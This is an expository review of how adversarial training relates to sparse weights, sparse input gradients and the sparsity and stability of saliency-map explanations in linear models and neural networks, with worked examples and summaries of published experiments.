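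Spreading the weight works here because a word is either present or absent, which limits how much changing one word can affect the output. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, consider an attacker who can change up to k features by any amount. Every linear classifier fails against this attacker, because a large enough change to one feature with a nonzero weight outweighs all the others. Their defence leaves out some vulnerable features and multiplies each remaining feature by its weight. It then discards the k largest and k smallest products and adds up the rest.

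### Changing the units

An l-infinity attack has the same numerical limit for every feature, so its effect depends on the units in which the features are measured. Suppose two independent measurements have strengths of 1 and 0.2, each with a variance of 1. With a budget of 0.25, soft-thresholding gives weights of 0.75 and 0, so the second measurement drops out.

Now the clinic records the second measurement in a unit a tenth as large, which makes its values ten times as large, so its strength is 2 and its variance is 100. When variances differ, Dan and colleagues' formula divides what remains of each strength by the feature's variance. The weights become 0.75 and (2 − 0.25)/100 = 0.0175, so the second measurement now has a nonzero weight, equivalent to 0.175 in the old unit. Without an attack, the change of units would not have affected any prediction.

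The change matters because it weakens the attacker, since a budget of 0.25 in the new unit is only 0.025 in the old one. If the clinic converted the budget along with the measurement, the classifier would drop the second feature as before. Pixels all have the same scale, so a single ε makes sense for them. For blood measurements, someone has to decide how far an attacker could move each one, and that decision helps determine which features the classifier keeps.

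Many engineers divide each feature by its standard deviation before training. The threshold then applies to a feature's strength relative to its spread, so noisy features are more likely to drop out. But this assumes that an attacker can change noisy features by larger amounts, which may not be true. For l2 attacks, rescaling turns the ball of allowed changes into an ellipsoid, as Dobriban and colleagues point out. This changes the proportions of the weights but does not set any to zero.

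### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose the two features with strengths 1 and 0.2 are neighbouring pixels. We can describe them equally well by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This 45-degree rotation preserves lengths and keeps the features independent with variance 1.

The robust weights of 0.75 and 0 on the pixels become 0.53 and 0.53 on their sum and difference. The classifier gives the same answers in both coordinate systems, but its weights are sparse only in the pixel coordinates.

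The rotation also affects training. In the new coordinates, the strengths are 0.85 for the sum and 0.57 for the difference. If the attacker can change the sum and the difference by up to 0.25 each, the best weights on them are 0.60 and 0.32. These are equivalent to weights of 0.65 and 0.20 on the pixels, so the classifier now uses the second pixel, which the original attack removed. In two dimensions, an l-infinity attack allows a square of possible changes, and turning the square by 45 degrees gives the diamond of an l1 attack, which here reduces only the first pixel's weight.

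*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out that rotating the coordinates leaves an l2 penalty unchanged but generally changes an l1 penalty, although merely reordering the features does not. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) cites a proof that the number of training examples logistic regression needs with an l1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any rotationally invariant method, the number grows at least linearly in the worst case. An l1 penalty therefore saves data if the relevant information is in a few of the chosen coordinates.

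Images are also commonly described by frequencies instead of pixels, as a sum of regular waves of light and dark. A weight on a single pixel of a 784-pixel image becomes 784 frequency weights, each 1/28 as large. Similarly, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that changing a few pixels can affect all the frequencies.

The design of a model can favour one set of coordinates without anyone choosing it. Faghri and colleagues studied linear convolutional networks, which slide filters across the input but still compute a linear function of it. Under certain conditions, if such a network has two layers and the data are separable, ordinary gradient descent approaches the solution whose frequency weights have the smallest l1 norm. The network is then as robust as possible to attacks that can change each frequency by only a limited amount. Any sparsity in its frequency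 weights might not be visible in its pixel weights.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses wavelets rather than pixels as the coordinates for handwritten digits. Wavelets are small patterns of light and dark at different places and scales, and a few of them describe a digit fairly well. The defence keeps the largest 2% of an image's wavelet coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result to a linear classifier. An l-infinity attack spreads small changes over the whole image, so discarding the smaller coefficients removes most of the attack.

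They tested this on 3s and 7s with a budget of 0.25, on pixel values from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Attacker knows only the classifier | 0% | 97.3% |
| Attacker also knows the defence | 0% | 94.6% |

They also prove that if the attacker doesn't know the defence, keeping only the K largest of N coefficients reduces the attack's effect to about K/N of what it was, or a fiftieth here. The proof treats the classifier's weights as random and assumes that the attack doesn't change which coefficients are the largest. Their strongest attack also relies on the second assumption, so an attacker who tries to change which coefficients are kept might do more damage than the table shows.

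In this defence, the images are sparse in wavelets, but the classifier's weights need not be. The selected wavelets differ from image to image, and each covers several pixels. An explanation could therefore be short in terms of wavelets but would be longer in terms of pixels.

### Whether sparse weights make a model robust

Although l-infinity training makes weights sparse, sparse weights don't necessarily make a model robust. Suppose a classifier for the clinic's three measurements puts all its weight on the third, which has a strength of 0.5. An l-infinity attack of 0.5 reduces its accuracy to 50%, however large that weight is. The standard classifier, whose weights are all nonzero, gets 93.7% under the same attack. Even a classifier that uses only the first and strongest measurement gets slightly less, 93.3%, and an l1 attack with a budget of 2 reduces its accuracy to 50%.

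Guo and colleagues prove a theorem that relates the two properties in linear classifiers. If the classes are equally common and the classifier is equally accurate on both, then

accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy × (average margin of the correctly classified examples) / (ε‖w‖₁)

They suggest that a very sparse classifier should therefore be relatively robust, but this doesn't follow, because the formula contains the l1 norm rather than the number of zeros and only gives an upper limit. For the classifier that uses the third measurement alone, the limit is about 140%, while the true accuracy is 50%. For l2 attacks, they derive an exact formula for the average distance to the decision boundary, and it has no particular connection with sparsity.

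Their experiments agree with the theory better than this criticism might suggest. They trained linear classifiers to tell 1s from 7s, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained, until about two of the 784 weights were left. As they removed weights, accuracy under an l-infinity attack of 0.1 tended to rise until accuracy on clean images began to fall. The average l2 change needed to fool the classifier stayed about the same or fell slightly. This pruning removes the pixels that the trained classifier relies on least, so it is a much better way to set weights to zero than choosing a feature arbitrarily.

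Guo and colleagues also pruned neural networks, by removing connections between their units. They prove that removing connections at random lowers, on average, an upper limit on how fast the scores can change with the input. The proof assumes that the other weights stay the same, but retraining can make them larger. In experiments with four kinds of network, moderate pruning improved resistance to both l-infinity and l2 attacks. But they note that two other groups who tested pruning at about the same time had reached opposite conclusions. A pruned network can still depend on every pixel, since the missing connections may be deep inside it.

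Guo and colleagues tested two published handwritten-digit networks that other software had compressed to a small fraction of their connections, and found that too much pruning made the networks less robust.

| Network | Connections removed | Accuracy under l-infinity attack | Average l2 change needed to fool it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
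| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The l-infinity attack here takes only one step, so a stronger one would probably lower all four accuracies.

The researchers got a similar pattern by penalising the activity of units inside the network, which makes more of them output zero for a given image. In LeNet-300-100, raising the share of inactive units in the last hidden layer from 45% to 76% increased accuracy under attack from 28.6% to 39.9%. At 95%, accuracy under attack fell to 21.0%, although accuracy on clean images was only 0.2 percentage points lower than at 45%.

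## From sparse weights to sparse gradients in neural networks

Setting one weight in a neural network to zero does not remove a feature from every prediction, because many weights connect each pixel to the output and one weight may act on every pixel in turn. The effect of an l-infinity attack is still approximately an l1 penalty, but on the input gradient instead of the weights.

### The gradient penalty

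Let L(x) be a network's loss on one training example. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each feature. The attacker can treat these numbers like the weights of a linear classifier and shift each feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is

loss after the attack ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

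Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for other attacks, using the matching dual norm of the gradient. It also considers training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. The mix halves the penalty, so training with ε = 0.25 adds about 0.125 times the l1 norm of the gradient to the clean loss.

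*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the formula's error is of order ε². Even a linear classifier has this error, because the loss is a curved function of the linear score. For the ill patient with a margin of 1.7 and weights of (2, −1, 0.5), an attack with a budget of 0.05 raises the logistic loss by 0.029, and the formula gives 0.027. With a budget of 0.5, the loss rises by 0.55, but the formula gives only 0.27.

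Most modern networks also have corners because they are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit max(0, x − 1) has a gradient of zero at x = 0.9, so according to the formula, a small attack can't affect it. But an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can raise x to 1.15 and the output to 0.15.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that for realistic attack budgets, the terms the formula leaves out may be larger than the one it keeps. This didn't happen in their experiments, where the damage from attacks closely followed the average size of the gradient, and training on attacked images had much the same effect as adding the gradient penalty directly. They also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and they suggest that away from the training data a network's gradients may return to roughly their state before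 training. The penalty applies only at the training images, so small or sparse gradients there don't guarantee the same for new images.

### Different features for different inputs

For two classes and the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −r, where r is again the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The penalty on an example is therefore about

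ε × r × (l1 norm of the margin's gradient)

In a linear classifier, the margin's gradient is w or −w for every patient, so each example penalises the same few weights, and a feature that helps less than its penalty hurts is dropped for every patient. A neural network, however, can have a different gradient at every input.

Suppose a clinic uses the score max(x₁, x₂) − 1, which is positive if either measurement is above 1. For a patient with measurements (3, 0.5), only the first affects the score, and the gradient is (1, 0). For a patient with (0.5, 3), the gradient is (0, 1). Each diagnosis can be explained by one measurement, but the clinic still has to take both. The linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1 has gradient (1, 1) for both patients, so an l-infinity attack of the same size can change it twice as much.

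Adversarial training could therefore produce a short list of features for each image without selecting the same set for every image. It could also lower the l1 norm of the gradient by shrinking every entry by the same factor, which would make the network more robust without making its saliency maps sparser.

Exact zeros are also less likely than in a linear model, where a single weight can stop at zero, the corner of the l1 norm, while the other weights keep changing. Training can't adjust a network's gradient entries separately, because changing one weight usually changes the gradients of many pixels in many images at once. So we should expect the gradients to be approximately sparse at best.

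### Sparse weights in robust networks

The early evidence was mostly about weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' remark about "more localized and interpretable" weights refers to a maxout network trained on handwritten digits. Each linear function in a maxout unit has a list of weights, called a filter, that researchers can display as an image. The paper shows some filters from a network with standard training next to some from an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, so the second network was more robust, but the researchers judged the filters' appearance only by eye.

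Mądry and colleagues looked inside a convolutional network that they had trained on the same digits. The first layer had 32 filters, of which the robust network used only three, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. A filter like this only rescales the image. Together with the ReLU that follows, it computes

max(0, αx − β)

for every pixel x, with constants α and β. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, any pixel darker than 0.2 gives an output of zero even after an attacker has brightened it by 0.3. These weights are about as sparse as they could be, but they don't select any pixels, because the filter passes over the whole image. They can still make the gradient sparse. A blank pixel has no influence through this filter, while the same pixel may matter in an image where it contains ink.

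The thresholds alone don't account for the network's robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built these properties into a network by hand, without adversarial training, an attack fooled it on every test image.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, wanted sparse weights to speed up a program that tries to prove that no attack within the budget can change a network's answer. They note that adversarially trained networks often have many layers with sparse weights, and they explain this by the l1 penalty in the linear case. But the effect was too weak for their purpose. With adversarial training alone, at ε = 0.1, the program could prove robustness for 19% of the digits it tried, with up to an hour for each. When they added l1 weight decay and set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero, this rose to 89%, with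 a limit of two minutes per digit, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Adversarial training alone had evidently left many weights that the network hardly needed.

Pictures published by other researchers suggest a similar pattern. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), the first-layer filters of robust networks look much sparser than those of a standard network, both for digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* also shows input gradients, which look sparser for the robust CIFAR-10 networks than for the standard one.

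A much larger comparison found the opposite for weights. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 public networks that resist l-infinity attacks with networks of the same designs that had no robust training. Overall, the robust networks' filters, about 616 million sets of 3 × 3 weights, were less sparse and more varied than those of the standard networks. The results for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were inconclusive.

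Part of the disagreement is about how to measure sparsity. Gavrikov and Keuper call a filter sparse if its largest weight is at most a hundredth of the largest weight in the layer. This measure counts unused filters and ignores zeros within the filters a network does use. They also mention that first layers are exceptions to the general pattern, and most of the early pictures showed first layers. In the first layer, nearly all the robust networks had many filters that respond to one pixel at a time and probably act as thresholds, as in Mądry and colleagues' network. The early observations may therefore be right about first layers without generalizing to the rest of a deep network.

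### Integrated gradients in one-layer models

Chalasani and colleagues measured attributions instead of weights. They began with a one-layer model, in which the two are directly connected. Its output is F(x) = A(w·x) for some smooth function A. In logistic regression, for example, A turns the score w·x into a probability.

At every point on the line from the baseline input u to the actual input x, the gradient is w multiplied by the slope of A. The slope varies along the line, but it is the same for all features at any one point, so the average gradient that integrated gradients use is also a multiple of w. The attributions have to add up to F(x) − F(u), which determines the multiple:

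attribution to feature i = [F(x) − F(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / (w·(x − u))

Each feature thus receives a share of the change in output equal to its share of the change in score. The blood classifier assigns the ill patient a 0.85 probability of illness, compared with 0.5 for the average patient. The three measurements contribute 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1 to the score of 1.7, so their attributions are 0.244, 0.081 and 0.020.

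A zero weight therefore gives a zero attribution for every patient. Chalasani and colleagues' theorem shows that adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features, so the formula links robustness to sparse attributions in one-layer models. An attribution is also zero when a feature equals its baseline value, whatever its weight. With a black image as the baseline, every blank pixel in an image of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution, so even a standard model has fairly sparse attributions on such images. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report the increase in the Gini index over standard training.

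### Gini gains on five datasets

They trained networks on three image datasets. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes and shoes instead of digits, they used the same type of network as Mądry and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 they used a much deeper one. They also trained logistic regression on two tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase. The first task was to predict which mushrooms are edible from properties such as colour, and the second was to predict which emails are spam from 57 numbers describing each email.

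For each dataset, they compared adversarial training with standard training plus l1 weight decay. The table gives the average increase in the Gini index of the integrated gradients and the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, both relative to plain standard training.

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, l1 weight decay | Accuracy lost, adversarial training | Accuracy lost, l1 weight decay |
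| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

On the two tabular datasets, l1 weight regularisation and adversarial training make attributions sparse about equally well. Under the closed formula, penalising the weights of a logistic regression also penalises its attributions. In the image networks, l1 regularisation does little to make attributions sparse, while adversarial training helps about as much as it does on the Mushroom data. The pattern was similar with DeepSHAP, another attribution method, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that sparse attributions in deep networks need not come from sparse weights.

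A small network shows how the two can come apart. Consider the score

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

All four weights on the features are 1 or −1, so none is close to zero. But at the input (3, 1) both units are active, x₂ cancels out, and the score is 2x₁, with a gradient of (2, 0). At (1, 3) only the first unit is active, and the gradient is (1, 1). So dense weights can give a sparse gradient at some inputs. The filters in Mądry and colleagues' network are an example of the reverse, because each has only one nonzero weight but still takes input from every pixel. L1 weight decay can remove connections throughout a network while leaving every pixel connected to the output.

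On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained networks had 100,000 training steps and the others only 25,000, so the length of training may explain some of the difference. On CIFAR-10, all the networks had 70,000 steps, and the gain from adversarial training was still almost four times as large, with a smaller loss of accuracy and an attack budget of only one of the 255 steps of brightness. Chalasani and colleagues also varied the attack budget and the strength of the weight decay on four of the datasets. Adversarial training gave sparser attributions for the same accuracy, most clearly on images.

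The gains are modest in absolute terms. In a vector like (17, 1, 1, 1), an increase of 0.06 in the Gini index means the largest entry's share of the total has risen by six percentage points, for example from 79% to 85%. On Fashion-MNIST, the network also lost nearly five points of accuracy in exchange for its gain, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that attributions became sparser with little loss of performance.

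For the logistic regressions, Chalasani and colleagues also averaged the size of each feature's attribution over all the test data. Several features that mattered to the standard Mushroom model had almost no effect on the robust one, and on Spambase far fewer features had a noticeable effect after adversarial training. Adversarial training thus selected a fixed set of features in these models, as the linear theory predicts. The Gini index results don't show this for the image networks, because the index is computed separately for each image, and every pixel could still be important in some image.

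### A theorem for two-layer networks

Chalasani and colleagues had no theory for networks with more than one layer. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for two-layer networks, which compute a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer of ReLU units.

Their training objective is a variant of the usual one. Let f(x) be the network's output and let the labels be 0 and 1. An attacker wants to raise the output for examples labelled 0 and lower it for examples labelled 1. The objective is

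average clean loss + average harmful change in f + λ × weight decay

where the harmful change is the furthest the attacker can push f in the wrong direction within the budget ε, and the weight decay is half the sum of all the squared weights. The middle term is ε times what mathematicians call a total variation, a measure of how much a function goes up and down. For a linear function, the harmful change is exactly ε‖w‖₁.

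With the loss |f − y| and outputs between 0 and 1, this variant is ordinary adversarial training plus weight decay. If an example labelled 0 has an output of 0.2 and the attacker can raise it to 0.5, the clean loss of 0.2 and the harmful change of 0.3 add up to the attacked loss of 0.5. With the logistic loss, the two objectives differ because the variant's penalty is outside the loss, so it doesn't fade when the network is confident.

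The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples n grows:

1. The number of ReLU units grows with n, while the budget ε and the weight-decay coefficient λ both shrink to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough, and the ratio λ/ε must approach a positive constant α. For example, there could be n units and ε = λ = 1/n^(1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples.
2. Training finds the best possible weights for each n, or comes very close.
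3. Since both penalties vanish, the clean loss dominates. The networks approach a function that has the lowest possible expected loss on clean data, at least along a subsequence of the sample sizes.
4. If several functions have that same lowest loss, the penalties decide between them. The limit is the one with the smallest sum of two quantities: the average l1 norm of its gradient over the data, and α times the Barron semi-norm, which measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent the function.

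For a linear function, that sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which still has a corner where any single weight is zero. For a network, Lunk and colleagues argue that the average l1 norm favours gradients that are zero for many inputs and sparse for the others, especially those near the decision boundary.

The proof requires the weight decay to stay comparable to the attack penalty, and it doesn't extend to ordinary deep networks, for which the necessary theory doesn't exist yet. The penalties also matter only when there is more than one best function, because they determine which one the networks approach. With the logistic loss, which is strictly convex, there is never more than one under the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem implies only that the networks approach that function, whether or not its gradients are sparse. Lunk and colleagues used the logistic loss or its multiclass version in their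 experiments, with attack budgets that don't vanish, so the rough formula with the gradient penalty may explain their results better than the theorem does.

An example with two features illustrates the theorem. In a central square both labels are equally likely, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. With 1,000 examples, standard training produced a very jagged boundary. Training against l-infinity attacks produced one with horizontal and vertical stretches, and training against l2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal one. Only the horizontal feature matters on a vertical stretch, and only the vertical feature matters on a horizontal stretch, so the important feature changes from place to place.

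However, the l1 penalty doesn't require such stretches. It measures a boundary's length as the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance it covers. In a square with sides of 1, the diagonal and any staircase between the same corners both have a length of 2. The l2 penalty uses ordinary length, which is 1.41 for the diagonal and 2 for the staircase. An l-infinity attack therefore removes the diagonal's advantage without favouring the staircase, so something else in training must have favoured the straight horizontal and vertical pieces.

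### How sparse the gradients are

Lunk and colleagues tested their explanation on real images with several measures. One is the Hoyer sparsity, which for a vector of d numbers is

(√d − l1 norm / l2 norm) / (√d − 1)

Like the Gini index, it is 0 if all entries have the same size, 1 if only one is nonzero, and unchanged if we multiply the whole vector by a constant. For (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 0.59, and for (17, 1, 1, 1) it is 0.83.

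The experiment closest to the theorem used a two-layer network with 4,096 units to tell frogs from ships in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.12 |
| Standard with weight decay | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 0.20 |
| Total-variation objective | 0.22 |

The increase is clear, but the gradients are still far from sparse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and noise made of 3,072 random numbers from a normal distribution has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. The robust networks' gradients are therefore about as concentrated as this noise, and the standard networks' gradients are even more evenly spread.

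Lunk and colleagues also studied deeper networks, with 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and 50 layers on ImageNet. In both, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient rose with the attack budget used in training, while its l1 norm fell. Even small budgets, which hardly affected clean accuracy, gave a much lower l1 norm and sparser gradients. The CIFAR-10 results varied very little across five training runs. The share of gradient entries below various fixed thresholds also rose, but it would rise even if every entry shrank by the same factor, so the Hoyer sparsity is better evidence.

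Most entries of the ImageNet gradients were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero, as we would expect if training can't adjust gradient entries one at a time.

Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 show that gradient sparsity depends on the type of attack used in training. In one, Lunk and colleagues varied the weight decay without any attack, and the Hoyer sparsity barely changed. In the other, they trained against l2 attacks of different sizes. This changed the l1 norm of the gradients and the network's accuracy and robustness, but the Hoyer sparsity changed little and even fell slightly as the attacks grew larger. The higher sparsity appeared only with l-infinity attacks, whose dual norm is l1, which agrees with the results for linear classifiers. So it isn't just a side effect of smaller gradients or of robustness in general.

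For one photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues computed gradients not only for the correct class but also for two incorrect ones, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The robust networks' maps were again sparser and less noisy than the standard network's. Their theory doesn't clearly predict this, because its penalty applies to the gradient of each class's score only on images of that class.

### Choosing an attack to shape the gradient

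If the attack determines the penalty on the gradient, one can also choose a penalty and derive the attack that would produce it. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) does this to get saliency maps with a particular structure. It changes how the network is trained without changing how the map is defined, whereas many other methods edit a noisy map after training.

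Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays a cost h(δ) for each change δ. The attacker's best net gain, to first order, is

maximum over δ of [ ∇L(x)·δ − h(δ) ]

and this becomes the penalty on the gradient. Mathematicians call it the Fenchel conjugate of h. An ordinary l-infinity attack has a cost of zero inside the budget and an infinite cost outside it, which gives the usual ε‖∇L(x)‖₁. Gong and colleagues derive three others:

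- For a penalty on patches of the image, the attacker may change each patch by a Euclidean length of up to ε. The penalty is ε times the sum of the l2 norms of the gradient in each patch, which favours maps where whole patches are zero.
- For an elastic net, which combines an l1 penalty with a squared one, the attacker may move each pixel by ε₁ for free and pays a cost of (|δᵢ| − ε₁)² / 4ε₂ for going further. The penalty is ε₁ times the l1 norm of the gradient plus ε₂ times its squared l2 norm.
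- For a map that matches human attention, changes are cheap where people don't look and expensive where they do. The network then has more reason to ignore the areas that people ignore.

For example, suppose a pixel has a gradient of 0.5, with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.05. The elastic-net attacker moves it by ε₁ + 2ε₂ × 0.5 = 0.06. This raises the loss by 0.03 and incurs a penalty of 0.0125. The net gain is 0.0175, which equals 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5².

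The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while Gong and colleagues' saliency maps show the gradient of p, the probability of the correct class. The loss is −ln p, so its gradient is the gradient of p divided by −p. They mistakenly multiply here instead of dividing, but this doesn't affect their argument when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, because p is then close to 1.

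They tested the method on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes.

| Training | Gini index of the saliency maps | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.47 | 89.0% |
| l1 penalty, ε = 0.01 | 0.57 | 90.5% |
| l1 penalty, ε = 0.10 | 0.66 | 78.9% |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 0.50 | 86.8% |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 0.53 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.57 | 87.7% |

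The plain l1 penalty, which comes from the l-infinity attack, gave the sparsest maps. Accuracy did not fall at the smallest budget, but it fell by ten percentage points at the largest. Patches raised the Gini index much less, but the index ignores where the pixels are, and a map with a few connected areas may be easier to read than one with fewer but scattered dots.

Gong and colleagues also tried adding the penalties directly to the loss, without any attack. According to the first-order formula, this should have nearly the same effect as training against attacks when the budget is small, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that it did for robustness. But the saliency maps, which Gong and colleagues judged by eye, showed none of the intended structure. They attribute this to the difficulty of minimising such a penalty. Another possible reason is that the penalty depends only on the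 slope at each training image, whereas training against attacks also depends on the loss a short distance away, where a ReLU may have switched on or off.

The strength of the attack also affected how sparse the maps were. With the l1 penalty, attacks of several small steps gave less sparse maps than single-step attacks. A single-step attack relies entirely on the linear approximation, so the l1 penalty may describe it better than it describes a more thorough search for the worst change.

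To check whether the maps kept the right pixels, Gong and colleagues used artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. With standard training, the saliency maps highlighted 44% of these pixels, and 16% of all the pixels they highlighted were correct. With the l1 penalty, the figures were 65% and 31%. Under a stricter scoring that also counted pixels showing only the object's location, the l1 penalty made both figures slightly worse. They attribute this to sparser maps leaving out the less important location pixels.

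Their last experiment used photographs of birds and records of where experts looked when identifying the species. The researchers modified the pure attack so that, in the areas experts looked at most, it changed the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, which made the network rely on those areas more. As they strengthened these changes, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps and in the experts' gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The experiment shows that training can pull a network's saliency maps towards human attention when the engineer supplies the attention data, which ordinary l-infinity training doesn't use.

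## Whether sparser explanations are better explanations

Adversarial training makes the saliency maps of image networks somewhat sparser. But a sparse explanation is of little use if it highlights the wrong pixels, or if it changes completely after a slight change to the image. Even an accurate one may not help people understand the model.

### A penalty on unstable explanations

Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is the same as standard training plus a penalty on unstable explanations. They measure instability with integrated gradients of the loss. The path runs from the original input x to a nearby input x′ instead of starting at a fixed baseline, so the attributions show how much each feature contributes to the change in loss between the two. The theorem holds for each example separately:

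loss at x + the largest ‖attributions from x to x′‖₁ = the largest loss at x + δ

On both sides, no feature may change by more than ε.

In the blood example, an attack with a budget of 0.5 raised the ill patient's loss from 0.17 to 0.72. Integrated gradients attribute 0.31 of this rise to the first measurement, 0.16 to the second and 0.08 to the third. All three are positive, so their l1 norm equals the whole rise of 0.55.

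Other changes can give attributions that cancel. Lowering x₁ by 0.25 reduces the score by 0.5, and lowering x₂ by 0.5 adds it back. The loss stays the same, but the attributions are about 0.08 and −0.08, with an l1 norm of 0.15. The penalty therefore also applies to changes that alter the explanation but not the loss.

If the loss is convex, as the logistic and hinge losses are, such changes can never give the attributions a larger l1 norm than the worst attack does. This norm is the average slope of the loss along the path times the sum of |wᵢ| × |change in feature i|. The sum is largest when every feature moves by ε, and the slope is largest when all those changes lower the margin, so the worst attack maximizes both.

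The theorem concerns a slightly different quantity from the one a reader of explanations would care about. Someone comparing two patients' explanations wants the attributions of the model's output, measured from the same baseline, to be similar. Chalasani and colleagues use the loss instead of the output, and they use the attributions along the path from one patient to the other instead of the difference between the two explanations. They justify both substitutions by intuition.

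The penalty also depends on the size of the attributions, so a model can lower it by shrinking all its weights. With half the weights, the attack on the ill patient would raise the loss by 0.35 instead of 0.55, although each measurement's share of the explanation would be the same. Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit with a similar property. If a one-layer model's output is H(w·x), its gradient can change by at most

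largest curvature of H × ‖w‖₂² × distance between the inputs

For the blood classifier's probability of illness, that is about 0.51 per unit of distance. But the gradient of its raw score is the same for every patient, so it would be perfectly stable under any kind of training. Stability only becomes a serious problem in deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Two kinds of stability in image networks

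Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in deeper networks in two ways. To measure input-side stability, they added random noise to an image without changing the predicted class, then compared the saliency maps from before and after using a standard measure of structural similarity. Adversarial training made the two maps more similar on all three image datasets.

They measured output-side stability with relative output stability, for which lower values are better. For each nearby image that the network puts in the same class, they divided the change in each entry of the map by the entry's original value. They then divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the change in the class scores. The measure is the largest such ratio among the nearby images. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable.

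| Dataset | Gini index, standard → adversarial | Relative output stability, standard → adversarial | Clean accuracy, standard → adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 89.9% → 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 90.9% → 80.5% |
| Imagenette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 96.3% → 70.8% |

The maps in this table are plain input gradients. Integrated gradients followed the same pattern, though their sparsity increased less on the first two datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, their Gini index rose from 0.61 to 0.71 and their relative output stability worsened from 4.25 to 4.48.

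Sparsity and output-side stability can conflict even when every explanation is correct. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) − 1 uses only the first feature at (2, 1.9) and only the second at (1.9, 2), although the score is 1 at both inputs. The gradient of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is the same at every input, but it is less sparse because it uses both features.

Part of the worsening may also come from the formula, which uses relative changes. If a map with two entries changes from (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.6), the relative changes are 0.1 and 0.2, and their combined length is 0.22. If a sparser map changes by the same amounts, from (1.4, 0.1) to (1.5, 0.2), the length is 1.00, because the small entry has doubled. Adversarial training also keeps the class scores from changing much, which makes the formula's denominator smaller. A robust network can therefore get a worse result than a standard one even if its maps look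 equally steady. This may be why the two kinds of stability moved in opposite directions.

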